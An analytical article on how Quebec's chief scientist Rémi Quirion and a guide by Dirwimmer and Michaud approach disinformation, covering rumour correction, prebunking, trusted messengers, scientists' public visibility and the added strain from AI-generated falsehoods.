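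Dirwimmer and Michaud summarise what is known about correcting false claims, which helps in judging the rumour detector. Corrections take so much work that institutions cannot make them on a large scale. They also give the false claim some extra publicity, and the people most susceptible to disinformation are less likely to find them engaging. People who are unsure about a rumour can still look it up in the rumour detector, as can officials and journalists who might otherwise repeat it. But the detector probably does least for those who already believe the rumour. Generative AI makes the imbalance between false claims and corrections worse, since inventing a claim now takes almost no effort while checking one still takes time.

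The guide therefore recommends preparing people in advance where possible, a technique known as inoculation or "prebunking". An official can rebut a particular claim before it spreads, or point out unreliable sources. Explaining the method of deception has the greatest benefit, according to the guide. For example, people who learn that the tobacco industry used false experts to prolong a debate about smoking may recognise the same trick in a debate about climate change. Teaching the method suits AI-made falsehoods better than correction does, because one lesson about false experts applies to any number of fake ones. Agence Science-Presse also runs training courses of this kind, and by the guide's reasoning these may do more good than the rumour detector.

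Who gives the warning matters too. Dirwimmer and Michaud advise public bodies against acting as arbiters of social debates, since this can feed the belief that the state censors people or tells them what is virtuous. They suggest working with other institutions that the audience finds credible. A news agency is therefore a better choice than a ministry, although a determined sceptic will point out that the FRQ supports the agency. In 2021, about 6% of Quebecers held conspiracy beliefs firmly and another 15% held them moderately, slightly below the rates for Canada. People with these beliefs distrust science less than they distrust its subordination to political and corporate interests, so a chief scientist who works closely with ministers and funds research would not be an ideal messenger for them.

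The guide also covers ways officials themselves might be tempted to mislead the public. In one scenario, a false story on social media helps an organisation's campaign. Dirwimmer and Michaud tell spokespeople not to repeat it, and also rule out fake accounts and AI-made imitations of people who have not consented. But the guide is informative rather than binding, and officials who follow it cannot stop others from producing fakes. Dirwimmer and Michaud do not address the regulation of platforms and AI, which they call a matter for governments.

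### Trusted but seldom heard

Quirion argues that scientists should be more visible. He told University Affairs that surveys show people trust researchers, but that researchers' voices "are often silent" in the media and on social networks.

The first claim has good support. In the survey evidence that Dirwimmer and Michaud cite, Canadians put scientists and professors at the top of the list of people they trust, ahead of friends and family, and put business leaders and elected officials near the bottom. However, a person can trust scientists in general and still reject what they say about vaccines, perhaps because he thinks the honest ones are being silenced. Dirwimmer and Michaud tell officials not to expect blind trust, and they conclude that evidence and science no longer have the influence in society that they once had. That decline should worry an adviser, even if trust in scientists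 is high.

The claim that scientists are silent is weaker, and Quirion himself gave some of the evidence against it. Earlier in the interview, he said that scientists had often appeared on television and in newspapers during the pandemic, and that science was generally more visible than it used to be. When he appeared on the popular talk show *Tout le monde en parle*, so many people visited the FRQ's website that it crashed. He may have meant that scientists are silent between crises, or that only the same few speak publicly. The second reading fits his remark that some researchers enjoy public speaking and others don't, but that "we have to expand the pool". He wanted scientists to start learning to communicate during their master's or doctoral studies.

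Researchers may reach more French-speaking Quebecers through television news than through social media. When asked how they get their news, 45% of French-speaking Canadians chose television, 28% news sites and 16% social media. They are also more likely than English-speaking Canadians to trust the media (45% compared with 37%). Young people are an exception. According to the guide, some of them use certain platforms as their main source of information, which makes them more exposed to content such as American influencers' views on gender.

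Making scientists more visible would help counter AI-made falsehoods among people who are unsure and want to hear from somebody they recognise. In an emergency, a scientist the public already knows can deny a rumour faster than a stranger can. But a well-known scientist is also easier to fake, because an imitator has hours of recordings to work from. People would therefore also need a place to check what she really said, such as a university's website.

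Real scientists can also mislead the public. Dirwimmer and Michaud describe researchers who spread misleading claims during the pandemic after straying outside their field, picking the studies that suited them or, like the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier, relying only on preliminary work. Guests who will comment on everything are rewarded on television, so putting more scientists on air without discipline about what they comment on would produce more such cases. Quirion's advice to his successor not to pretend to have all the answers would also be useful to these scientists.

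Visibility helps least when the person rejecting the evidence is a politician. The attacks on science in the United States under Donald Trump shocked Quirion, who summed up the attitude behind them as "I have different facts, and they are equally valid." He said that he and other advisers were having to relearn how to talk to elected officials, and that the same could happen in Quebec. His model depends on politicians accepting the evidence as evidence even when they overrule it, as with the caribou. If a minister can ask a chatbot for a fluent case against any finding, an adviser may have to defend the finding before explaining what follows from it. Quirion's answer was to work even more closely with politicians, officials and civil society. By 2025 Quebec had science advisers in twelve municipalities, according to the Fonds de recherche du Québec, so more politicians could argue with an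 adviser in person.
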